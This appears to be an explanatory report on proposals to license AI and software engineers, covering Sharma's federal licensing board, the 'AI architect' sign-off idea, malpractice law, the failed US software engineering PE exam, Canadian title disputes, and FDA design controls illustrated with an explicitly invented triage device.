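NSPE would build on an existing licence. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025), by a law professor at Fordham University, makes a much longer case for a new one. It starts from the claim that harmful AI comes from bad engineering decisions, made by people who either don't know how to do better or have orders not to. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and care within months, some of them built, tested and deployed in four weeks. A review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use.

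Some of these decisions are technical. A model that predicts house prices in Oaxaca will be inaccurate if engineers train it on data from Seattle. Others are ethical. Sharma's example is COMPAS, a risk score used in bail and sentencing. A high score meant a high chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. But among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely to have received a higher risk score. When groups reoffend at different rates, no design can give scores both the same meaning and the same error rates for every group. Somebody has to choose between the two, and Sharma points out that engineers now make that choice.

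The market does little to correct bad decisions, because a company gains by releasing first and other people bear most of the harm. According to Sharma, the large companies held back their chatbots because they worried about problems such as false answers and bigotry, until ChatGPT's launch in 2022 made waiting too expensive. Google had also built a tool that could identify strangers from a photograph and decided not to release it. Clearview AI then released one, although its founder had no real background in AI engineering and worked from open-source code and research papers. On this view, one company's restraint doesn't protect people for long, so a rule has to bind everyone who sells these systems.

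Buyers can't correct the market either, because they can't judge what they are buying. Sharma compares an AI system to a pill, since nobody can tell what either one does by looking at it. Her best example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia accurately but treated asthma as protective. Patients with asthma did die less often, but only because doctors treated them sooner. The researchers noticed the mistake because they had designed the model to be partly transparent, and most models aren't. A hospital that used such a model to decide who could wait might have delayed care for the patients who needed it most.

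Sharma doesn't expect regulators or courts to solve this alone. Regulators are slow, struggle to hire experts and listen too much to the industry, while claimants often cannot prove that a system harmed them, or how. She wants the federal government to create a licensing board for AI engineers. States license most professions, but AI crosses state borders too easily for them to license its engineers. Practitioners and members of the public would sit on the board, which would first define AI engineering. Training a model would count, and configuring one probably would too. The board would decide whether compiling the data and testing the result also count.

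Anyone who did this work on commercial products would need a licence, and the degrees leading to it would have to cover safety and ethics. The board and the professional associations would then write binding standards. Sharma considers the existing codes too thin and would like something closer to psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts developed over six years through literature reviews, field tests and public comment. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who did not meet the standards, and a tribunal could order retraining, impose a fine, restrict the kind of work the engineer may do, or revoke the licence.

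A licensed engineer could also cite the standards when refusing an order. Sharma notes that a hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if the doctor would have to give substandard care. By the same reasoning, an agency could not make its engineer skip the error rates for people with irregular work if the standards required them. The licence would belong to the engineer, who could take it to another employer or start a company. Sharma thinks this would weaken the largest firms, whereas licensing companies or models would strengthen them. Small firms would still have to find and pay licensed engineers, which might give the largest firms an advantage.

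Academic research and open-source contributions would be exempt, on the grounds that a physician who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. The comparison works less well for open source than for research, because anyone can download an open model, whereas a laboratory doesn't give experimental drugs to anyone who asks. Sharma's own account of Clearview shows the harm that can result. A company that built an open model into a commercial product would presumably need licensed engineers for that work, but by then nobody could hold the original developers to the standards.

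Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has proposed treating software developers as professionals for malpractice purposes, is more sceptical about doing the same for AI engineers because their field is young and has few agreed standards. Sharma answers that these are reasons to professionalize, since doing so would force the field to mature. She points to American medicine in the mid-1800s, when perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and to the licences and longer courses that followed. But those courses could teach new sciences such as bacteriology. If a board enforces standards before AI engineers know which methods work, it may punish people for not following unproven ones. Sharma herself notes that cleaning the training data was once the accepted remedy for bias and is no longer considered enough.

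David Evan Harris, a policy adviser in California, mentioned an earlier version of the paper at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2024, according to Fordham.

### An AI architect

Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), researchers at University College Dublin, made a narrower proposal in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* They suggested a regulated profession of "AI architect". A company's architect would certify its product, much as a chartered civil engineer certifies a structure. The company would need that certificate to put a "Trustworthy AI" stamp on the product, but could still sell it without the stamp.

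*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) goes further and proposes that legislation require an architect to sign off on certain AI systems. The architect would take part at set points in development and deployment and oversee any substantial change afterwards, which is closer to responsible charge than signing finished work. The architect would also sign off on a company's explanations of its system's decisions, because a bank might otherwise give a rejected applicant a convenient reason instead of the true one.

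The proposal addresses employees' fear of refusing to approve a system. The architect's professional duties would override duties to the employer, as they do for an in-house solicitor, and a company that dismissed an architect for carrying them out could face a claim for wrongful dismissal. An "ethics lead" has no such protection today, and a company can abolish the post.

NiFhaolain and colleagues also looked at which professions already carry this kind of responsibility. Ireland regulates 229 professions, and 69 of them require professional indemnity insurance, which compensates people for losses caused by a professional's mistakes. All 69 deal with risks to health, safety or rights, and those that deal with rights include accountants, estate agents and insolvency practitioners. So there is a precedent for regulating work that can deprive people of money or legal entitlements without injuring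 them. Anyone who wants a licence to cover decisions about benefits and loans needs that precedent, because NSPE emphasises public safety.

Governments could start by requiring an architect for every AI system they buy, and extend the rule to other sectors later. This would be practical because a state that orders a benefits system can put the requirement in the contract without first amending its engineering law or removing the industrial exemption. NiFhaolain and colleagues also suggest a test that could count against their proposal, which few advocates of a licence do. They would compare projects that had an architect with projects that did not, to see whether fewer human rights violations followed.

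### The malpractice argument

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may disregard what others in the trade usually do. In a malpractice case, the defendant is judged by what competent members of the profession customarily do, as established by testimony from other professionals. American courts have refused to apply the malpractice test to computing. Sharma cites *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital*, in which a federal court in New Jersey held in 1992 that clients place special trust in professionals because professional codes and state licensing hold them to higher standards. The court called that trust "unwarranted" when no such code binds the person. A federal court in Minnesota took the same view in 2014. Sharma concludes that courts will keep refusing until AI engineers have a licence that depends on following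 mandatory standards.

A licence could therefore expose individual engineers to a new kind of lawsuit, which Sharma counts as one of its benefits. People harmed by an automated decision have usually signed no contract with the system's maker, and courts once let only clients sue a professional for financial loss. Courts later let some third parties sue too. In a 1968 case against an accountant, a federal court in Rhode Island asked why an innocent person who had relied on the accounts should bear the loss when the profession could insure against it and pass on the cost. But a person accused of fraud on the basis of a benefits system's output has not relied on anything, so a court might have to extend the principle.

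Sharma expects licensing to help claimants in two ways. If the standards required engineers to record their decisions, as doctors record consultations, a claimant could more easily find out where the mistake arose. And if engineers carried insurance, a successful claimant could collect more than the engineer's own savings would cover. Employers would probably pay the premiums, as hospitals do for doctors, and would then have a financial reason not to press their engineers into poor work. These measures might not help against a signer employed by the state, who might have immunity. A licensing board could still discipline that person, and Sharma relies on discipline partly because she accepts that civil suits face many obstacles.

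Knight and Leveson of the ACM task force objected that courts and insurers would end up defining good practice. The worry is reasonable. For instance, an insurer might refuse to cover any method it didn't recognise, and engineers would then avoid a better method because it was new.

Sharma thinks the malpractice test guards against this, at least in court, because judges and juries must defer to the profession's view of proper care. An engineer who held a minority opinion would be safe from liability as long as responsible experts supported it. She cites research on medical cases which found that the malpractice system separates valid claims from frivolous ones quite well, and that its errors usually favour the doctor. She also expects the threat of lawsuits to push engineers into writing the standards they now lack.

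Sharma's own history of medicine gives Knight and Leveson some support, though. As doctors lost favour with the public and the courts, insurers gained influence over medical standards. Doctors turned to state legislatures, which capped damages and wrote practice guidelines into statutes, where the guidelines went out of date. Sharma believes the federal government could prevent a repeat by keeping insurers in check and leaving standards out of statutes. But that would rely on a government she elsewhere considers too slow and too open to lobbying.

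Because the malpractice test defers to custom, it can also protect engineers when the customary practice is poor. Suppose most engineers release claims systems without measuring the error rate of the human reviewers. An engineer who does the same would have a good defence. A licence would make it easier to sue that engineer, but the suit would be no easier to win until the profession adopted a better standard.

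### Who gains from a licence

Engineers who already hold a licence would gain from a law that requires one. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which dates its founding to 1934, exists in large part to promote licensure and describes strong licensure laws as a core value. It has also faced the criticism that licences mainly protect the people who hold them. In 2019, a column in its magazine complained that some powerful politicians had come to see licensure as a barrier to innovation and jobs.

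NSPE's interest also affects which licence it wants. It wants the professional engineer's licence to be the only one required and holds that splitting it by discipline weakens it, a position hard to reconcile with a separate licence for AI engineers. Under the single licence, engineers would still judge for themselves whether they were competent to approve a claims system. Sharma's board would instead examine people in AI engineering, and could create different licences or tiers as the field developed.

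Sharma, a law professor with no engineering licence to protect, takes the charge of self-interest seriously. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some of the requirements are absurd. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she thinks bad licences for some trades do not show that every licence is bad. Even severe critics accept licensing where customers cannot judge the quality of a service and mistakes can do serious harm, and she thinks AI is such a case.

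Sharma also proposes safeguards to stop professionals from using their control of the board to keep competitors out or go easy on colleagues, as she says medical boards have done. The AI board would have lay members with a real interest in enforcement, and as many non-practising AI engineers as practising ones. It would have an adequate budget and publish information about its disciplinary work. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could enforce the standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accounting. She adds that the FTC can already act against boards that restrict competition, and cites a Supreme Court case about dentists in North Carolina. But that case concerned a state board, so it might not restrain the federal one she wants.

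This is a fair answer to the claim that licensing is always a racket. It leaves open whether a licence would improve AI systems, and Sharma's main evidence on that point is the history of older professions.

### Everyone who builds, or one person who signs

These proposals would require licences for very different numbers of people. NSPE's current position applies to people who design and develop AI systems as well as those who oversee them, and would hold the rest of the technical team to the same professional and ethical standards. Sharma would license everyone who does AI engineering on commercial products. The AI architect and the individual in NSPE's letter to NIST would each be one accountable professional among many unlicensed colleagues.

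Licensing everyone who works on an AI system has some advantages. The person who prepares the training data may be the only one who knows that a group of claimants is missing from it, and the risk of losing a licence would give that person a reason to speak up. A manager would also find it harder to get around a refusal if every possible replacement had the same duty. But the board would have to define AI engineering and keep revising the definition, and thousands of people would need examinations to continue in their current jobs. With a single signer, the law only has to define which systems need a signature.

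Sharma's proposal also includes a single signer. In 1981 two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. One engineer argued that each member of the design team was responsible only for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, making whoever gives a product final approval responsible for everything from selecting the data to the last attempts to break the system before release. A legislature could adopt that rule without licensing the rest of the team, but this would lose much of the change in professional culture that Sharma hopes for, and she doubts that a new standard of care would achieve much without that change.

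A voluntary form of personal sign-off already exists for software that controls physical equipment. In NSPE's *Engineering Licensure as the Bedrock of AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), Ben Amaba describes a certificate from the certification body NICET for one professional in responsible charge of integrating the software, with authority to stop work. Candidates need three to six years of experience and take a 125-question exam, and certificate holders must recertify every three years. But a private certificate cannot by itself give anyone the authority to stop a project. The employer or the customer has to grant it, and an employer who dislikes the result can take it away.

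A legal requirement for a signature would fix that, but it would tempt the company to look for an engineer who rarely refuses, since it needs only one signature. Protection from dismissal helps an architect who already has the job, but not a strict candidate who is never hired. A public agency could reduce the problem by choosing the signer itself when it buys a system, or by requiring the vendor to disclose whether another engineer had already declined to sign.

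## The case against: what happened when software engineers could be licensed

A law that required a licensed engineer to approve each claims system would need licensed engineers who understood software, and the United States has very few. Software engineers there have been able to get a professional engineer's licence since 1998, but hardly anyone took the national software engineering examination offered from 2013 to 2019.

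### Texas and the ACM

Texas was the first state to license software engineers, starting with Don Bagert in 1998. *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers* (Wittliff, 2012) reports that the state's board later licensed more than 60 others based on their experience. The board also wanted an examination, and asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for help.

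The ACM's council appointed an advisory panel, which asked the Texas officials why they wanted to license software engineers. The officials said they wanted to assure public safety. The panel's members agreed that no licence available at the time could do that, and in May 1999 the council voted to oppose licensing as premature and ineffective. *Not Now, Not Like This*, which defends the council's position in Communications of the ACM, argues that there are no building codes for programs, so nobody knows how to write a test that would qualify a person to sign off on a program.

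The panel was divided over what the ACM should do. Some members thought the states would license software engineers anyway, so the ACM should help them do it well. Some hoped that licensing would make the field mature, as Sharma now expects it to do for AI engineers. The majority feared that the ACM's involvement would persuade people that somebody knew how to guarantee safe software. Several council members also suspected that the licensing bodies wanted the fees, since programming was attracting more people than the traditional branches of engineering. That suspicion may have been fair, but the ACM's members had an interest too, because some would have had to take the exam.

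In June 2000 the ACM left the committee it ran jointly with the IEEE Computer Society. Communications of the ACM reports that the council felt the committee had become too closely associated with promoting licences. By then the council had also heard from a task force, chaired by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, on safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure can injure or kill people. Its members included an expert on certifying aircraft software, a lawyer, an ethicist and a vice president of Guidant, which made implantable medical devices. They met NSPE, the examiners and supporters of licensing, and concluded unanimously that a PE licence for people who write such software would be neither practical nor effective in protecting the public.

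### The examination and its 81 candidates

The IEEE carried on without the ACM. Two of its bodies joined NSPE and the Texas board in sponsoring a national examination, which NCEES, the state boards' joint council, approved in 2009 after ten boards had asked for it. NSPE cited an IEEE Computer Society survey in which nearly 63% of software engineers agreed that they should have a licence if their work affected public health, safety or welfare. Phillip Laplante of Penn State, who chaired the committee that developed the examination, predicted in *Safe and secure software systems* that at least ten states would require a licence for certain software engineers by 2013, and that probably all states would within a few years.

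The first sitting took place in April 2013. Candidates had eight hours for 80 multiple-choice questions and could bring books. By 2017, after five annual sittings, NCEES had counted 81 candidates, or about 16 a year. Its rules call for a review when an examination attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its directors decided to stop after April 2019. (The figure of 81 leaves out the last two sittings. Nineteen people had registered for the first of them.)

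Tim Miller, who directed the examinations at NCEES, gave two explanations in NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018): few people with software degrees were taking the FE, the general examination that comes first, and candidates were hard to attract when the boards weren't regulating software engineering.

The sponsors had largely accepted that second condition. Wittliff, NSPE's president, wrote that they had not aimed to change the industrial exemption for engineers who work on their employer's own products. In IEEE Spectrum's *Licensing Software Engineers Is in the Works*, Laplante said most software engineers, including those in government and large companies, would not need the licence. It was for people who sold their services directly to the public, alone or through a small company. Laplante suggested others might take the examination because it would help a consultant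 win clients and the licence was a "badge of honor".

Even Texas required very little. Its version of the exemption, reproduced in NCEES's *Software Engineering Practice Standards Licensure Guide* (2012), expressly counts computer software as a product. The examination's supporters wrote the guide to help state boards. Michigan was one of the first ten states to agree to offer the examination, which was first held six months before the state's MiDAS system opened to claimants. But by Laplante's description, neither the agency's staff nor its contractors' employees would have needed a licence to build MiDAS.

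Few software engineers wanted a licence when few jobs required one, so the 81 candidates don't show what would happen if the law required it. An agency that needed a licensed engineer's signature to release its claims system would have to find such an engineer or pay for one of its staff to qualify. Civil engineers get licensed more often than other engineers, largely because they submit drawings to public authorities.

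The exemption can't be the whole explanation, because it also covers most chemical engineers in industry. In April 2017, 317 people took the chemical engineering examination for the first time, compared with 15 for software, although far more people work in software. Software engineers seem to have had other reasons for avoiding the examination, such as the FE and perhaps a feeling that the licence belonged to another profession. A legal requirement would make them take it, but would not make it more relevant to their work.

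David Vickers, a member of IEEE-USA's licensure committee, writes in IEEE-USA InSight that some public bodies would like to require licensed engineers for software contracts, but too few exist, and engineers don't get licensed because so few contracts require it. He suggests that public bodies start by favouring bidders who promise to use a licensed engineer. A state could try this cheaply before passing a law, to see whether demand for licensed engineers increases the supply.

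Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, concludes from the same history that licensing AI developers is unpromising, and expects more from audits before release and accountability afterwards. That conclusion is sensible if the new licence would be as optional as the old one, but it is less convincing as an argument against a compulsory licence, because Hadley partly attributes the failure to the exemptions in Texas and weak enforcement.

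### The task force's arguments today

The task force finished its work long before anyone thought of licensing AI engineers, and it mostly considered licensing everyone who writes safety-critical software. Some of its arguments are much weaker if the law requires only one licensed person per release.

*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* objected that the FE examination covered chemistry, fluid mechanics, statics and thermodynamics, and that a student who learned all that would have had little time left for computer science. Universities have since moved closer to what the licence requires. The task force knew of no accredited American degree in software engineering, whereas IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) counted 21. But Aaron Collins, another member of IEEE-USA's licensure committee, still found that many competent software engineers have backgrounds that don't prepare them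 for the FE. For those who can pass the FE, Collins recommends the PE examination in computer engineering, which includes operating systems, processor design and networks.

Those subjects matter for the software inside a pacemaker, but someone approving a benefits system mostly needs statistics. The mismatch is at least as bad for AI as it was for ordinary software. Requiring only one signer doesn't help, because that person still has to pass the examination, and a good statistician without an engineering background might never qualify. A separate examination for signers could address this, but it would probably attract few candidates each year, and NCEES has already dropped one examination for that reason. A state would have to pay to keep the new one going.

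The task force also objected that there was no agreed body of knowledge to examine. An IEEE committee was compiling one for software engineering, but it had deliberately left out the special skills that safety-critical systems require. Researchers had also done little to test which techniques worked. Supporters of licensing responded by surveying practitioners. *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* describes the study that Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton used to derive the exam's contents, and IEEE Spectrum reports that more than 300 IEEE members were surveyed. The resulting specification gave 17.5% of the questions to requirements, 15% to safety, security and privacy, and 12.5% to testing. Such a survey is a reasonable way to learn what competent engineers do, but it cannot establish that their practices make software safe.

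AI is in much the same position in 2026. There is good mathematics for choosing a threshold that keeps errors below a stated ceiling, but a supplier and an outside tester can still mean quite different things by "hallucination rate". It is hard to imagine them differing that much over what the strength of a steel beam means. A signer would need to know only enough to judge a deployment checklist, and experts might agree on that much fairly soon. Until they do, the ACM council's worry about false assurance applies even more to a signature than to a licence, because claimants would take a signature to mean that a particular system is fit for use, and not just that the signer is generally qualified.

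Examinations also go out of date. The task force noted that examiners typically took three years to update one, and that most states issued licences for life, usually without requiring further training. It asked whether someone who had graduated in 1970 and learned nothing since was still qualified to write safety-critical software. The problem is worse for AI, which changes faster.

But an examination for signers doesn't have to cover particular models. The number of test cases needed to estimate an error rate is the same as it was in 2001, and most of the topics in the 2013 examination, such as testing and tracking versions, change slowly. The lifelong licence is a more serious problem, but a state could fix it by making signers requalify every few years, which would be easier with a small group than with a whole workforce.

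PE examinations aim for "minimal competence", and Knight and Leveson thought such a standard would have little effect on the quality of safety-critical software. They didn't expect the standard to rise, because nobody would accept a test that kept many people out of a field with a shortage of workers. They also doubted that multiple-choice questions could measure the relevant skill. NCEES had stopped using any other kind after candidates brought legal challenges over their marks.

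Thornton (2012), in *Professional Licensure for Software Engineers*, defends the low bar. Academic examinations separate the A students from the B students, whereas a licensing examination only has to establish that a person is competent enough. Thornton compares it to a driving licence, which gives every driver the same privileges whatever their score. The comparison is helpful, but most places also make learners drive a car before licensing them, and the software examination had no equivalent. A practical test for signers would give candidates the file on a flawed claims system and check whether they refused to approve it. Marking that fairly would take time and lead to appeals.

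The licensing standard matters more for a single signer, who may be the last person able to stop a bad system, than for one coder among hundreds. It would also be easier to raise. If a company with 500 developers needs two or three signers, a hard examination doesn't leave it short of programmers. But the company might have to wait for a signer, and it would complain to legislators about the delay.

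The task force had a lot of trouble deciding who counts as a software engineer. It listed requirements writers, designers, coders, testers, librarians and project managers, and asked whether a person who uses a spreadsheet or designs a website is practising software engineering. Language models have made the question harder, because an official can change how a model handles thousands of claims by rewriting its instructions, without writing any code. A rule that requires only one person to sign avoids most of this difficulty.

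The law would still have to define which systems need a signature. Laplante and Thornton had a proposal for this, which the 2012 guide adopts. A state board would ask whether the software

- controls a device that could directly harm someone if it malfunctioned;
- puts a person's or company's assets at more risk than everyday business does;
- exposes identifying information in a way that would break the law; or
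- interacts with other systems in a way that does any of these things.

MiDAS would probably have met the second test, since it could order people to repay benefits and pay penalties. A system that ranks hospital patients controls no device and doesn't affect anyone's assets, so it might not be covered unless it leaked their records. Loan software may not be covered either, because a lender could say that refusing an application is routine business. The guide concedes that no list can sort all software into two groups and leaves the decision to each board. A sign-off law could do better by naming the decisions it covers, such as those on benefits, credit and medical priority.

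Knight and Leveson also objected that software crosses state lines, so a company might need its engineers licensed in every state where it had an office or sold the product. This objection is weak for a state's own benefits system, whose signer needs only one licence, but stronger for a national lender, whose signer might need dozens. Wittliff expected the common examination to make it easier for states to recognise each other's licences, and Sharma would avoid the problem with a federal licence.

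The task force specifically considered approval by a licensed engineer and doubted that it would assure safety. Most licences name no branch of engineering, so a structural engineer with a few programming courses could approve a claims system. This argument is as good in 2026 as it was then, and it applies fully to a rule with one signer. But the objection is to using the existing licence, and a special qualification for signers would resolve it.

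The remaining obstacle is the industrial exemption, which the task force expected to cover virtually everyone who writes safety-critical software. The usual justification, given in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, is that the employer keeps the duty to protect the public and the liability for failing to. The exemption would still defeat a law that only extended the present engineering rules to AI, but not one that required a signature before a system could be released. Anyone who wants compulsory signatures would have to overcome the exemption, which the supporters of the 2013 examination chose not to challenge, perhaps wisely, since Wittliff reports that companies resisted even what they did propose.

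The task force also worried about malpractice suits. Instead of a licence, it preferred a mixture of regulation, standards, better education, independent inspection and legal remedies, with each industry choosing what suited it.

### Canada's quarrel over a title

Canadian regulators have instead put much of their effort into controlling who may be called a software engineer. In August 2022 the country's 12 engineering regulators and their umbrella body, Engineers Canada (2022), declared that only licensed engineers may use this title and similar ones in computing. The dispute was already more than twenty years old. When the ACM voted in 1999, engineering bodies were suing Memorial University of Newfoundland for offering a programme called software engineering outside its engineering college.

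The dispute went to court in Alberta, where the provincial regulator, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA), tried to stop two companies from using the title "software engineer". The companies were Jobber, which makes software for managing invoices, and iStock, a stock photo business owned by Getty Images. *Engineering regulators stand firm* (Snyder, 2024) reports that Jobber's chief executive threatened to move the company's headquarters out of the province, and that 30 technology executives complained to the premier that the dispute made it harder to hire.

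In November 2023, the government amended the engineering act to let anyone use the title "software engineer". A few days later, the court ruled for the companies, holding that their employees who used the title were not practising engineering, as Mondaq reports. APEGA appealed because it feared the ruling would weaken its control over other titles. In July 2024, the Court of Appeal found that the new law had made the appeal moot, but added that some of the lower court's comments set no precedent. APEGA (2024) took this to mean that only "software engineer" was exempt.

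Alberta's amendment did less than the publicity suggested: it loosened the rules on job titles but not those on engineering work. APEGA's *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* (2023) stresses that people who practise engineering in the technology industry still need a licence, and that companies offering engineering services still need a permit.

Other provinces still restrict the title "engineer". In British Columbia, a court ruled against David Hilderman, a politician who had called himself an engineer in campaign material without being registered, according to Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Court Ruling Confirms Title Protection Over "Engineer"*. Hilderman told CTV News that engineering regulators were "pretty much completely irrelevant" to the technology industry. In 2024, Ontario's regulator gave the data company Secoda 15 days to remove the title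 from its website. Secoda's co-founder asked the premier to follow Alberta, but the attorney general's office told Snyder it was not considering any change.

Ontario's regulator, Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO), also defines the work. The policy in PEO's *Unlicensed Practice Enforcement FAQs* lists three conditions for software to fall within professional engineering: it is part of a product that already falls within professional engineering, such as an elevator or a nuclear reactor; its use puts life, health, property or public welfare at risk; and designing it requires engineering principles. The wording suggests that all three must hold, in which case a benefits system fails the first. PEO's summary leaves that condition out, so a bold regulator might argue that a system like MiDAS needs a licensed engineer because it puts people's property at risk. The regulator would still have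 to show that designing a logic tree requires engineering principles.

Alberta is replacing its engineering act with the Professional Governance Act, which received royal assent in May 2025 and combines nine statutes on the professions, according to the Government of Alberta's *Streamlining professional governance legislation*. The province made the general regulation under the new act in January 2026, and APEGA (2025) expects to move to the new system in early 2027. The exemption for "software engineer" is part of the old act, and it is unclear whether it will carry over.

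A 2025 Ontario case, though unrelated to software, shows where a Canadian regulator has real power. Benabdallah Chouchaoui, who had never held a licence, applied to the city of Windsor for building permits with drawings that carried an engineer's seal. The engineer had sealed only 19 of the 48 pages that bore it. Chouchaoui's conduct broke an earlier injunction, and the court jailed him for 14 days and ordered him to pay about $21,000 in costs, according to Canadian Lawyer's *The Association of Professional Engineers of Ontario v. Chouchaoui et al*. Forging the seal was useful because a seal helps an applicant get a building permit, whereas a claims system needs no such permit before release.

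## The case for making the manufacturer responsible: medical device design controls

Some software needs permission before release, but not from a licensed engineer. In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for diagnosing or prioritizing patients generally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The law makes the manufacturer responsible for the device and requires the manufacturer to follow design controls, the documented steps for planning, reviewing, testing and approving a design. The company chooses who carries out these steps, and those people need suitable education, training and experience, but no state licence.

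Supporters of this model think safety depends on what an organisation does over months. No single engineer is likely to know the statistics, the clinical practice and the staffing of a night shift, but a required process can bring in people who between them know all three. The model also avoids two of the obstacles that the software engineering licence faced. Nobody has to write an examination, and the industrial exemption doesn't matter because the duty falls on the company.

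In 1990, Congress gave FDA the power to require design controls after findings that faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). FDA added the controls in its *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), which took effect in June 1997. Because the rule had to apply to surgeons' gloves as well as software, it specified which steps companies had to take but not how to take them.

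A company that skips a required design control step breaks the law even if its device works perfectly. The device is then considered "adulterated", and the FDA can act against it and against any person responsible for the violation. Benefits software and loan software aren't medical devices, so a legislature would have to pass a new law to treat them this way. The EU's AI Act will similarly require developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system with procedures for design control.

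### A triage threshold, step by step

Suppose a company makes a device for hospital emergency departments. The device uses each patient's symptoms, vital signs and history on arrival to mark the patient as urgent or able to wait. If its confidence falls below a threshold, it abstains and a triage nurse decides. The company, the device and the figures that follow are invented.

The company starts with a plan that sets out the work and who is responsible for each part. The former US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also required the plan to describe how different groups would contribute to the design. Setting a threshold requires such contributions because data scientists can calculate the effect of moving it, but clinicians have to decide how many missed emergencies are tolerable, and somebody has to find out how many nurses hospitals have overnight.

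Next come the design inputs, which are the requirements the device must meet. They have to address the needs of users and patients. The company sets three:

- no more than 0.5% of the patients marked as able to wait turn out to need urgent care;
- the device abstains on no more than 25% of patients;
- a nurse sees every abstained patient within ten minutes.

The rule required a procedure for resolving conflicts between inputs. The first two can easily conflict, because a higher threshold usually means fewer missed emergencies but more abstentions. Choosing a compromise is largely a decision about how much risk patients should bear, and a designated person had to sign it.

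The design outputs are the design itself, in enough detail for someone to check it against the inputs. Here they include the trained model, a threshold of 0.92, the nurse's screen and the instructions for use. The company also has to identify which outputs are essential for the device to work properly, and the threshold would surely be one of them.

People from every function involved hold a formal design review at suitable stages. The former rule also required a reviewer with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. That reviewer might ask why all the records used to choose 0.92 came from one teaching hospital, or whether anyone had looked at children separately.

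Verification then checks the outputs against the inputs. The company runs the device on 6,000 patient records that it kept out of training. The device abstains on 1,200 of them, or 20%, and marks 3,600 as able to wait. Nine of those 3,600 needed urgent care, a rate of 0.25%, and the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.44%. These results meet the first two requirements.

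The company tests the third requirement through validation, which checks whether the device meets its users' needs in actual or simulated use. It simulates a night shift with one nurse on duty. Patients on whom the device abstained wait 35 minutes because the screen lists them below everyone marked urgent. The device fails even though the model worked as designed. The company changes the screen so that these patients count as urgent until a nurse has seen them, and it adds a minimum number of nurses to the instructions. It must then validate the new version. An engineer who had only the results on the 6,000 records would have had no reason to refuse approval.

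Design transfer ensures that the production version matches the approved design. For software, this can be as simple as checking that hospitals receive a threshold of 0.92 and not a value left over from testing. Automated checks can miss such errors. FDA notes that manufacturers have recalled devices after automated readers failed to catch label errors, and it requires a designated person to examine at least a sample of the labels the readers have passed.

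A year later, hospitals complain that the device abstains too often, and the company wants to lower the threshold to 0.88. It has to document, test, review and approve the change before any hospital receives it. All these records go into a design history file, where an investigator could trace the threshold to the requirement behind it and see who approved each one.

### Who signs

The Quality Management System Regulation replaced the former rule on 2 February 2026. It takes most of its requirements from ISO 13485, an international standard that regulators in many other countries already use. FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar and expects the change to save the industry roughly $530 million a year, net of costs, mainly because companies will no longer have to follow two overlapping sets of rules.

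| Step | Former US rule | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Approval as the design develops | Approval before issue, with signature and date |
| Inputs | Signature and date of a designated person | Approval, with signature and date |
| Outputs | Signature and date before release | Approval before release, with signature and date |
| Review | Names of the reviewers, including an independent one | Names of the participants |
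| Verification and validation | Names of the people who did the work | Results and conclusions |
| Transfer | Signature and date on the production specifications | Record of the results; approval of the specifications, with signature and date |
| Changes | Approval before use; signature and date on the change record | Approval before use, with signature and date |
| Release of finished devices | Signature and date of a designated person | Identity of the person who authorised release |

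FDA originally proposed to require the signature of everyone who approved a record. Manufacturers objected that this seemed to cover all records and went further than either the old rule or ISO 13485. FDA agreed and dropped the requirement, but added that where the standard says "approved", it means the document has a date and a signature, which can be electronic. So inputs, outputs and changes still need signatures, although anyone who reads only the text of the new regulation could easily think they don't.

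FDA has taken missing signatures seriously in the past. *Warning Letter Failure to Validate Software*, reproduced on the website of the software vendor Ofni Systems, shows the agency criticising a company whose documents had dates and approvers' names but no signatures.

The loss of the independent reviewer may matter more. ISO 13485 calls for specialists and people from the functions concerned, but doesn't expressly require anyone from outside the stage under review. Careful companies will probably keep using an independent reviewer, but a company in a hurry could let the people who chose the threshold review their own choice.

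Unlike an engineer's seal, these signatures do not require anyone to vouch personally for the whole device. One person may sign the requirements, another the design and a third the release, and the release signature mainly confirms that the finished product has passed its planned checks. Supporters of the model can reply that nobody could honestly vouch for a whole device, and that several informed signatures are better than one uninformed one. But the company chooses all the signers, and the US rule gives them no special protection if they refuse to sign.

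### Updates within approved limits

A company that significantly changes a device normally needs new permission from FDA, which is awkward for a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the company seek that permission in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each.

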